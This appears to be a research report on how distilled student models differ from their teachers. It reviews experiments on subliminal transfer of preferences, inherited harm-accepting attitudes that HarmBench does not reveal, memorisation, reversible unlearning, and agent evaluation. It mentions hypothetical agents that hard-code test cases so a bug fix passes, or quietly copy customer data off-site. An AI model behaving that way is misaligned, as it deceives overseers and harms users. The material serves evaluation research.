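Accurate models often agree by chance, so Stanton and colleagues used a student of a different teacher as a control. In one experiment, the best student agreed with its teacher, a combination of five networks, on 86% of images. Students of other teachers often agreed with that teacher nearly as much, so most of the agreement came from student and teacher both being right.

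Limited capacity cannot explain these results, since the student was often as large as the teacher. Limited data explains some of the gap, because a student can match the teacher on its training images and differ elsewhere. But the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. In a simplified experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000, although the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training reached a different, worse solution. They conclude that imperfect optimisation is a main cause of the gap.

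*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied how much data the student received. With a tenth of the teacher's CIFAR-100 images, a network trained on correct labels reached 35% accuracy and a distilled one reached 61%. With all the images, the figures were 74% and 77%. Across data sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy from distillation also gained most in agreement with the teacher, though none reached 100% agreement.

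The two studies are compatible, although Lanzillotta and colleagues present their result as a revision of the earlier conclusion. A student with little data is much worse than its teacher, so it has a lot to gain from copying. Once the student is about as good as the teacher, copying also brings over the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues had already found that greater fidelity helped when the teacher was clearly the better model. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although Stanton's group also saw low fidelity in a test on film reviews.

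Matching the teacher's top answers is also weak evidence that a student's confidence is reliable. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a student can rank the answers as its teacher does and still be poorly calibrated. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with combined teachers, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

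### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

A student is also harder to match to its teacher when the teacher's answers vary. Suppose the teacher answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and the developer collects a separate answer to train each student. A student that memorises its answer will always say "yes" or always say "no", so two such students have a 42% chance of contradicting each other. Variation that appeared among one teacher's answers now appears as differences between students. If the developer collected five answers per question and the student copied their proportions, it would typically miss the true rate by about 20 percentage points, compared with 46 for one answer.

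In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into ten copies of the smaller DistilGPT2, using one answer to each biomedical question, and found that the students' replies varied noticeably less than the teacher's. In another experiment, small random changes to a student's starting weights made the finished students differ much more from one another. A developer who has tested one student therefore cannot assume that another trained by the same recipe will behave the same way.

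The evidence that distillation narrows the range of a model's replies is mixed. When Cui and Pei gave 20 students the same answers and the same starting weights, the students' replies varied slightly more than the teacher's. In principle, a student can also learn the teacher's variation from one answer per question. If the training set contains many similar questions, their answers will differ in roughly the right proportions, and the student can generalise across them.

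Using five answers per question instead of one raised the correlation between the teacher's and students' variation (R²) from 0.071 to 0.138, and a weighted version raised it to 0.152. A model that Cui and Pei fine-tuned directly, without distillation, scored 0.151, so even the improved students tracked their teacher's uncertainty only weakly. Both models are very small by current standards.

### Can an observer tell teacher from student?

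Counting matching answers works for classifiers, but long replies rarely match word for word. Hasan therefore uses the guessing game described at the start, in which an observer tries to tell the two models apart. The game sets the number of prompts q, the amount of computation t and the class of observers 𝔸 (for example, programs that see only the text of a reply). The student passes if no observer in 𝔸 has an advantage greater than ε. Hasan calls this standard "bounded behavioural indistinguishability".

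Hasan wrote templates that produced 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising, contradictory instructions, and medical or legal questions. The teachers were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with a smaller student from its own family. The students trained on their teachers' replies to 4,000 of the prompts, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The other 1,000 were for testing.

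Hasan measured similarity by converting each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible score. The observers were a language model that judged two replies side by side and two small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, trained to label a single reply as the teacher's or the student's.

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
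|---|---|---|
| Similarity to teacher, Qwen | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Similarity to teacher, Llama | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT's advantage, Qwen | 0.278 | 0.098 |
| DistilBERT's advantage, Llama | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| RoBERTa's advantage, Qwen | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| RoBERTa's advantage, Llama | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Side-by-side judge's advantage, Qwen | 0.158 | 0.081 |

Distillation clearly made the students more like their teachers. The similarity scores are hard to interpret alone, because the students already scored about 0.8 before they were trained on any of the teacher's replies. Similarity can also rise while agreement on a particular behaviour hardly changes. When the number of training prompts for Qwen grew from 500 to 4,000, similarity rose from 0.834 to 0.862, but agreement on whether to refuse rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. Choosing prompts on which the models disagreed most worked no better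 than choosing them at random within each category.

### How to read an advantage of 0.081

Hasan showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept only the 53.4% of pairs for which it chose the same reply twice. The judge's advantage of 0.081 means that it identified the teacher's reply in 58.1% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For the rest, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, which is no better than guessing, so its advantage over all the pairs was about 0.043.

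A low advantage may also reflect a poor judge. Indistinguishability depends on the best observer in the class, and any one observer gives only a lower limit on what the best could achieve. This judge was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose choice depended on the order of the replies almost half the time. DistilBERT reached an advantage of 0.098 on the same pair of models after seeing only one reply at a time. An ideal judge could do at least as well with two replies, so this judge must have missed some evidence. On Llama's replies, RoBERTa had almost no advantage, while DistilBERT had an advantage of 0.045. A human expert, or a program that chose its prompts to expose differences, might do better than any of them.

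A guessing advantage of 0.098 implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.2 on these prompts. The advantage grows with the number of replies, so a student that is hard to recognise from one reply may be easy to recognise after an afternoon's use. If DistilBERT identifies either model correctly 59.8% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 replies will identify the model about 84% of the time, and a vote over 101 replies about 98% of the time.

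The judge recognised the distilled Qwen student most easily on prompts about style and format, prompts with typing errors or other noise, technical questions and coding. It did little better than chance on summaries, general questions, ambiguous requests and sensitive topics such as medicine. The result on sensitive topics is weak evidence that the student kept the teacher's cautions. DistilBERT and RoBERTa averaged only about 50% accuracy across categories, but their highest accuracy for Qwen was on sensitive topics, at 58.3%. After reading the replies, Hasan concluded that the student usually remained cautious on such topics but qualified its advice less consistently than the teacher.

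These figures come from template-based prompts and two pairs of small models, and Hasan gives no confidence intervals. If the judge was given all 1,000 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.081 is about 0.04 to 0.12.

### Does a good replacement have to be indistinguishable?

Most people who use a distilled model want a cheap model that can do their task, and they have no reason to care whether an expert could tell it from its teacher. Requiring the student to be a perfect copy could even make it worse. Hinton and colleagues observed that a small model usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

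Two recent studies show that a distilled student can copy its teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that much of the agreement a student gains through distillation is on wrong answers. Two competent models already agree on many right answers without distillation, so there is less agreement to gain on those. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests networks that classify the sprays of particles produced in physics experiments. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network trained alone. It also made far fewer mistakes on the background events that the teacher classified correctly. In some groups of events, however, the network trained alone did better than the teacher, and distillation made it perform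 worse.

Where a distilled model differs from its teacher, the difference may be an improvement, but comparing the two models cannot show whether it is. The tester needs another standard, such as correct answers or an expert's opinion. Even a higher overall score is not enough, because gains on common questions can hide losses on rare ones. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* notes that distillation can alter a model's social biases without affecting the usual measures of performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report the losses that matter for the intended use, and should not treat a retained score as sufficient evidence of success.

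Hasan narrows the comparison in a second version of the game, where the observer sees only verdicts on the replies, such as whether each one refuses, includes a medical caution or recommends a professional. A student that makes the same decisions as its teacher but always writes in bullet points would be a good replacement for most users. The observer could easily identify it from its text, but not from these verdicts.

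A low advantage on the verdicts would still not show that the distilled model can stand in for its teacher, because a rare difference can do serious harm, as with the bank's assistant. A developer worried that the distilled model leaves out medical warnings would need to test for that separately.

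## What passes from teacher to student that task tests do not show?

Developers usually accept a distilled student because it does its task about as well as the teacher. Task performance is weak evidence about its other traits. The student may have picked up a preference or a habit of judgement that nobody meant to teach it, or lost something the teacher had. Even two models that now give the same outputs may change differently with further training.

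### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeat the experiment in these steps:

1. They give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
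2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, discard every reply that contains anything else, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a student on these lists, which means training an already trained model further. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the student named the cat 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists.

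Skills can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words and then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by as much as 32.5 points, to 59.8%.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose a network has one adjustable weight, w, and two outputs, 2w for a trait and 3w for something unrelated. A teacher and a student both start as copies of this network with w = 1. Training the teacher on the trait raises its w to 1.1, which also raises its unrelated output from 3 to 3.3. The student is then trained only to produce 3.3 as its unrelated output. To do so, it must raise its own w to 1.1, so its trait output rises from 2 to 2.2, just as the teacher's did. If the student were a different network whose trait output was −2w, the same training would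 lower its trait output instead.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount δ, and let J be the table of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the unrelated outputs. The teacher's unrelated outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

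δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the unrelated data are. If the teacher's own change was one step of training on some task, the student's error on that task falls as well, or stays the same. With a different starting network, the student has a different J, and the overlap can be negative.

The proof covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It also gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps and find that part of the alignment remains. They also describe a version of the experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only the extra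 outputs on images of random noise, and then recognises digits much better than chance.

### When teacher and student differ

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with independent starting weights. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another developer's model scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the student's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

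In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects in small language models with 160 million weights. The models in the table have the same design and training texts, but some had different starting weights or were trained on the texts in a different order. A student counts as a success if it gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student does.

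| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median rise in probability among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both starting weights and text order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Text order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start therefore makes the effect far stronger, but it is not necessary. The table does not give the odds for a developer who trains one student, because the medians leave out the failures and the experiment covered many training settings.

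*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation in which a system prompt about cats acts roughly like a fixed push to the teacher's internal activations. The push also affects the numbers the teacher writes, and a student can fit those numbers by learning the same push. Its effects on unrelated text are partly specific to each model, so a student built on a different model gains less from learning it.

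Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared in the teacher's data, and 40–92% of the effect survived in their 160-million-weight models, though only 5–36% survived in a set of larger models. Comparing the frequencies statistically could show that a data set came from an unusual teacher, but not which trait the teacher had, such as a love of cats.

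### Why a test can miss the preference

The effect depends on how the developer trains the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only weights added to the model. They varied its rank, which limits how many independent changes training can make to each block of weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

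Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. A student with all its weights trained on 25,800 lists named the cat only 3% of the time, but the effect appeared when they used far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also produced the effect without LoRA, by altering the teacher's activations directly. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights made the effect stronger, though one might expect them to weaken it. Feng and colleagues report the step size that gave the strongest effect in each case, so their 87% doesn't show how strong the effect usually is.

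The result also depends on how the test is worded. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned the teacher's choice, the wolf, in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

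A developer who suspects a particular trait should therefore ask the student about it directly, look for it in ordinary replies, and repeat both tests under the system prompts used in training and in deployment. Comparing the results with those of a second student, trained on data from a version of the same teacher that lacks the trait, shows how much of any change comes from training in general. These tests do not help with traits that nobody thinks to look for.

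### Correct answers from a teacher that accepts harm

Many developers train models on another model's worked solutions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) test whether such solutions pass on the teacher's attitude to harm. They trained two versions of the model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it.

In ManagerBench, a model running an operation must choose between meeting its target and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. A control version, trained in the same format on material without the safety content, avoided harm in 48.6%. All four scored between 74.0% and 74.5% on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

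The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers to questions that all four versions had answered correctly at least once. They trained separate students on the answers from the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. The students came from different base models, so the theorem about a shared starting point does not apply.

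| Student | Teacher | Avoided harm | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 62.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 51.5% | 64.2% |

The two Granite students of the altered teachers differ by one correct answer out of 1,131, but one avoids harm almost twice as often as the other. They would pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a margin of 3 points, because even if they disagreed on 20% of the questions, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend only about 2.2 points either way.

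The questions were identical and every answer was correct, so the difference must come from how the teachers wrote their answers. Tang and Yen looked for places where one teacher would have chosen a different next token from the other. These made up about 2% of the text, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens did not shrink the gap much. A gap remained when a third model paraphrased all the answers.

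Tang and Yen did not train any students on the control teacher's answers, so the comparison with the original teacher could include some effect of the extra training. The comparison between the two altered teachers avoids this problem because both had the same kind of training. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the Granite students hardly differed. The teachers were also made to disagree, so two ordinary teachers might have smaller effects on their students.

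A standard safety test would not have revealed the shift. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied 20.5% of the time, and the student of the original teacher complied 21.0% of the time. The shift appears only when a model has to weigh harm against a goal. The harm-avoiding students also gave up their goals more often when only property was at risk, so a developer would need to test for that too.

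### What the student leaves behind

Large language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) examine how much of this memorisation passes to a student. They trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, then trained two copies of a model with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and the baseline was trained on the text alone.

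Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and continued it with greedy decoding. A passage counted as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student reproduced only 18 (0.9%). The student was nevertheless slightly better than the baseline at predicting new text.

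The 0.9% overstates what distillation does, because the 1,955 passages are by definition ones that a model of the student's size did not memorise from the text alone. The comparison with the baseline is better evidence, because both models are the same size and read the same passages, and the student memorised less than half as many. An exact match is a strict criterion, but the student also memorised less than the baseline when Borkar and colleagues counted near matches.

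Students can still inherit private text from their teachers. Compared with students trained on the teacher's probabilities, those trained on its written outputs inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. Borkar and colleagues also cite a study of machine translation in which students usually inherited what their teachers had memorised. Forgetting protects people whose details appear in the training data, but it would be a fault in a service that has to quote statutes. In either case, the developer can give teacher and student the openings of the relevant passages and compare how they continue.

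The evidence that distillation makes models less trustworthy is weaker. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, from November 2026, measures truthfulness and ethics by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to good and bad answers. For example, one pair contrasts the true statement that fortune cookies come from San Francisco with the false one that they come from China. The result is a log-odds score, for which lower is better. The study also measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

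Its method adjusts a distilled student to improve these scores. For a student with 760 million weights, the ethics score improved from −3.51 to −3.81, while perplexity rose only from 16.49 to 16.71. If the logarithms are natural, the odds in favour of the good answer rose by a factor of about 1.35. This shows that a model's preference for good answers can change noticeably while its general performance stays almost the same.

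But the tables only compare students before and after repair. They do not include the teachers' scores, so they cannot show that distillation caused the problem. A student might score as well as its teacher, or better. Finding out would require testing the teacher on the same questions, and preferably also a model of the student's size trained without distillation.

### Same outputs, different response to training

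The two toy networks described at the start of the report always give the same output for the same input, although one has the weights 3 and 2 and the other 6 and 1. For an input of 1, both return 6. If each is trained towards an output of 7, using one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.01, the first network's weights become 3.02 and 2.03, and its output rises to 6.13. The second network's weights become 6.01 and 1.06, and its output rises to 6.37, nearly three times as far. The effect of a training step depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight, which cannot be determined from the outputs alone.

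This matters when a developer wants to remove a dangerous capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the average difference was close to zero. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle in the same way.

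All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained each on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the model with the random start learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with multiplication and division.

In practice, no oracle is available, so developers suppress the capability directly, for instance by training the model to give nearly uniform probabilities on Korean text. Such suppression is easy to undo. When Lee and colleagues trained a fresh student on the suppressed model's outputs, the student behaved similarly but relearned the capability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the removed material.

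Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing random noise into the suppressed model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the capability harder to recover but required more training. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off.

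The models may have disagreed on some prompts even though their average difference on English and Korean text was near zero. The formerly bilingual model may have kept traces of Korean that an unusual prompt would bring out. It would still have passed an ordinary comparison of outputs, but the retraining test distinguished it from the oracle. Lee and colleagues ran that test with several step sizes and judged each model by its fastest recovery, because someone trying to restore a capability would choose the step size that worked best.

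The formal definitions can account for further training if a training step counts as another kind of input. The weights then become part of the system's state, and two models are equivalent only if they still behave alike after every possible course of training. Comparing their current outputs covers only the case of no further training. Few pairs of models would meet this standard exactly, so a tester would choose the kinds of training that matter, apply them equally to both models, and check whether the results match within a margin.

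Tang and Yen gave the students of the original and harm-accepting teachers the same additional safety training, using pairs of better and worse replies. The gap in harm avoidance shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points between the two Granite students, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 between the two Qwen students. A developer relying on such training to remove an inherited attitude would therefore have had much less success with Qwen than with Granite.

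## How are agents that act over many steps compared?

Unlike a chatbot's replies, which change only the conversation, an agent's tool calls also change its surroundings. A coding agent edits files, installs software and deletes folders, and each later command acts on the results. Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report. One opens the right file and repairs it in ten steps. The other opens a file with a similar name, edits it, and spends thirty steps on error messages that the first agent never sees. The agents may differ only in which file they chose to open, but after that choice they face different problems.

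The tester has to restore the files, databases and web pages to the same state before every run. A recording of an old agent's run is of limited use for testing a new one, because it contains no reply to commands that only the new agent issues. OpenAI therefore used a second model to imitate tool replies in its replays.

Agents that run the same model can still behave differently, because much of their behaviour depends on the scaffold, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what it sees after each step. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, both running Claude 3.5, on the same 289 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports in which an agent must change a program's code so that its tests pass. SWE-agent solved 69 tasks and Agentless solved 117. On 78 tasks (27%), one succeeded and the other failed.

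### How one wrong step can cost the rest of a run

The standard analysis of early mistakes concerns behaviour cloning, in which an imitator learns to copy an expert's decisions in the situations the expert met. A student agent trained on its teacher's recorded runs is an example. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that an imitator that chooses wrongly in a fraction e of the expert's situations can lose up to about eT² steps' worth of reward over T steps.

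*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The imitator makes its first error at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. It may then be in a situation that the expert never met, for which its training did not prepare it. In the worst case it does everything wrong from then on and loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The average loss is therefore

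eT + e(1 − e)(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)ᵀ⁻¹ ≤ eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 steps. The sum is only 4.9, because the first error, when there is one, comes on average about halfway through the run. The loss can reach 10 if the errors all come at the start. For example, an imitator that is wrong at the first step in 10% of runs, and at no other step on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 0.001 but loses all 100 steps in those runs.

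If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be eT, or 0.1 steps, a hundredth of the limit. An agent comes close to this if it can recover from its errors, for example by noticing that it has opened the wrong file and closing it. Training can also teach an imitator how to continue after its own mistakes, if the expert shows what it would do in the situations the imitator reaches. If the imitator's error rate in those situations is also e, it makes only eT wrong choices per run on average. On-policy distillation applies this kind of training to text.

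An agent cannot recover from some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong customer. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, an imitator that can question the expert does no better than one that learns only from recorded runs.

Later work narrowed Ross and Bagnell's claim. Their limit applies to an imitator with a given error rate, and doesn't address how many expert runs it takes to reach that rate. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in their worst case, a learner can match the expert perfectly after seeing a single expert run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss can make the imitator's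 performance loss grow in proportion to T instead of T².

Let E be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run of T steps. The loss is then at most E × T. Longer runs contain more expert decisions to learn from, so for a fixed number of runs, E need not rise with T, provided the rule does not become more complicated. Doubling the length of the runs then doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. If a run earns one point for success and nothing for failure, the loss is at most E, however long the run.

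These results limit what a tester can infer from recorded steps. If a student agrees with a deterministic teacher on 99.9% of the steps in the teacher's 100-step runs, it departs from the teacher's path in at most 10% of its own runs. Its success rate could therefore be the same as the teacher's or up to 10 percentage points lower, and the tester has to run the student to find out which.

### Equal outcomes and equal procedure

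Testers usually score a complete run by its result. Cherep and colleagues argue that this can hide important differences. In their example, two agents repair a bug and both agents' code passes all the tests, but one agent has written special rules for the failing cases, while the other has found and corrected the general fault. Suppose a calendar program gives February 2024 only 28 days. The first agent adds a rule for February 2024 and the second adds the rule for leap years, so a user would notice no difference until 2028.

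Cherep and colleagues define the problem using a score M and a property of interest φ, such as robustness. M does not identify φ if two policies can have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test has to give different results whenever φ differs.

In the debugging example, checking February 2028 or reading the code would be enough to expose the first agent's shortcut. An agent's procedure matters more when it leaves no trace in the result. For example, an agent that copies a customer database to an outside server while fixing a bug may produce exactly the same code as one that doesn't.

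An agent's procedure can also help predict its results under conditions that the test left out. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 study of walking robots by Raffin and colleagues, in which a simple controller that produced a fixed rhythm was competitive with trained neural networks on the usual benchmarks. When the robot's sensors became noisy, the networks did much worse, but the simple controller kept working because its rhythm did not depend on the sensors.

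The order of an agent's steps, such as whether it searched before it read, matters little to someone who can check the finished work thoroughly and has confined the agent to a copy of the files. It matters more to someone who cannot check the work or has given the agent access to things it could damage. A developer could add cost, privacy and safety to the score, but Cherep and colleagues argue that this works only for properties someone has already identified. That limitation is a good reason to examine runs, but not to require identical ones, since a new agent may have found a shorter route.

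### Finding the steps that successful runs share

Successful runs seldom consist of the same steps, so a line-by-line comparison would reject many of them. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a program that looks for the steps all successful runs share. The program merges a few successful runs into one diagram, using image comparison and a language model to decide when two screenshots show the same state. It then treats a state as essential only if it lies on every path from the start to a successful end, so a loading screen that appears in two of three runs is optional. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right place.

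The researchers built such a diagram from three successful runs of an agent that tested an extension for the code editor VS Code. The program then correctly classified all 25 further runs (11 successes and 14 failures). But the 11 failures labelled as product bugs came from a machine where the researchers had not installed the extension, so the experiment offers little evidence about other faults. The program was worse at explaining failures, and recognised only one of the three that the agent had caused. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small.

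Three runs are a small sample to learn from. A harmless step that occurs in 80% of correct runs has a 51% chance of occurring in all three, and the program would then reject correct runs that skip it. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%.

The method also allows any number of extra steps. In Torabi Dashti and Basin's terms, it checks obligations but not prohibitions. A run that reaches every essential state would pass even if the agent deleted an unrelated folder on the way.

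### Recognising an agent by its habits

Oderinwale's method compares how often agents take different kinds of action. It reduces each run to actions such as "read file", "edit" and "run test", and joins frequent sequences into single patterns. A classifier trained on these patterns matched 85.7% of new runs to the right agent, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points when no task appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier was not simply recognising tasks.

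Some of the habits are easy to see. In Claude 4's runs, 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another. The classifier's accuracy varied widely. It was nearly perfect on scaffolds that prescribe the order of steps, but it often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, both of which ran in SWE-agent.

To measure how far apart two agents' habits are, Oderinwale uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

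JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where p and q are the probabilities with which the two agents use each pattern. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how varied an agent's choices are. The divergence is 0 for identical habits and 1 for agents that have no pattern in common.

| Pair of agents | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A teacher and its distilled student | 0.250 |
| Models of one family from different generations | 0.518 |
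| One model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

Changing the scaffold therefore altered an agent's habits about as much as changing to another generation of model.

An agent's habits can also help predict failure. When DeepSeek-V3 ran in a scaffold called Moatless, 80% of the runs with at least five edits in a row failed, compared with 59% of the others. Hard tasks may lead to both repeated edits and failure, so this does not show that the edits caused the failures.

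### A student trained on its teacher's runs

Oderinwale compared a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which is the open model Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on the teacher's runs. Both ran in SWE-agent. Oderinwale analysed 284 of the teacher's runs and 498 of the student's on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked.

The student used every kind of action that the teacher used. They also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and then immediately running a test. The teacher did this 9.7 times as often as the baseline for all agents, and the student did it 6.0 times as often.

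These two agents were the most alike of any pair in the study, but their divergence of 0.25 is still large. Two agents that only edit or test would have a divergence of 0.26 if one edited 79% of the time and the other 21%. The resemblance also depends on how finely the actions are described. The student had all the teacher's broad kinds of action, but only about a fifth of its more specific tool patterns.

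The student's choices were less varied than the teacher's, with an action entropy 0.41 bits lower. This is about the difference between choosing evenly among 32 patterns and choosing evenly among 24. The student might therefore have fewer alternatives when its usual approach fails, although Oderinwale found that its successful runs were less varied than its failed ones.

The student's runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure more closely could help students succeed, but a gap of 1.1 percentage points without a margin of error is weak support. Even a real gap could arise because easy tasks make both success and the teacher's usual steps more likely.

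It is hard to tell from this comparison what distillation contributed, for two reasons. The student attempted at least 214 tasks that have no teacher run, and different tasks may require different actions. The study also has no runs by the original Qwen model in the same scaffold, which would show how closely the student resembled the teacher before it trained on the teacher's runs.

### Testing for a decline with repeated runs

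A developer who changes an agent's model or instructions usually wants to know first whether the agent now fails more often, which engineers call a regression. One run of a task cannot show this, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that repeats each task and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the interval begins just above 85% and the agent passes.

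Comparing two versions takes more runs. Bhardwaj's formula gives 215 runs of each version for a test with 90% power to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. He estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so this test would cost at least $2,150 for a single task. It is often cheaper to run many tasks once with each version and pair the results, as in the equivalence tests described earlier. But that measures the average change across tasks, so it may miss a decline on one important task.

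Bhardwaj's rule for declaring a regression has less statistical power than he claims. It requires the observed fall to be both statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest fall that matters. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule will detect the regression only about half the time, however many runs the tester adds. Bhardwaj claims in one of his theorems that the rule can achieve any power the tester chooses.

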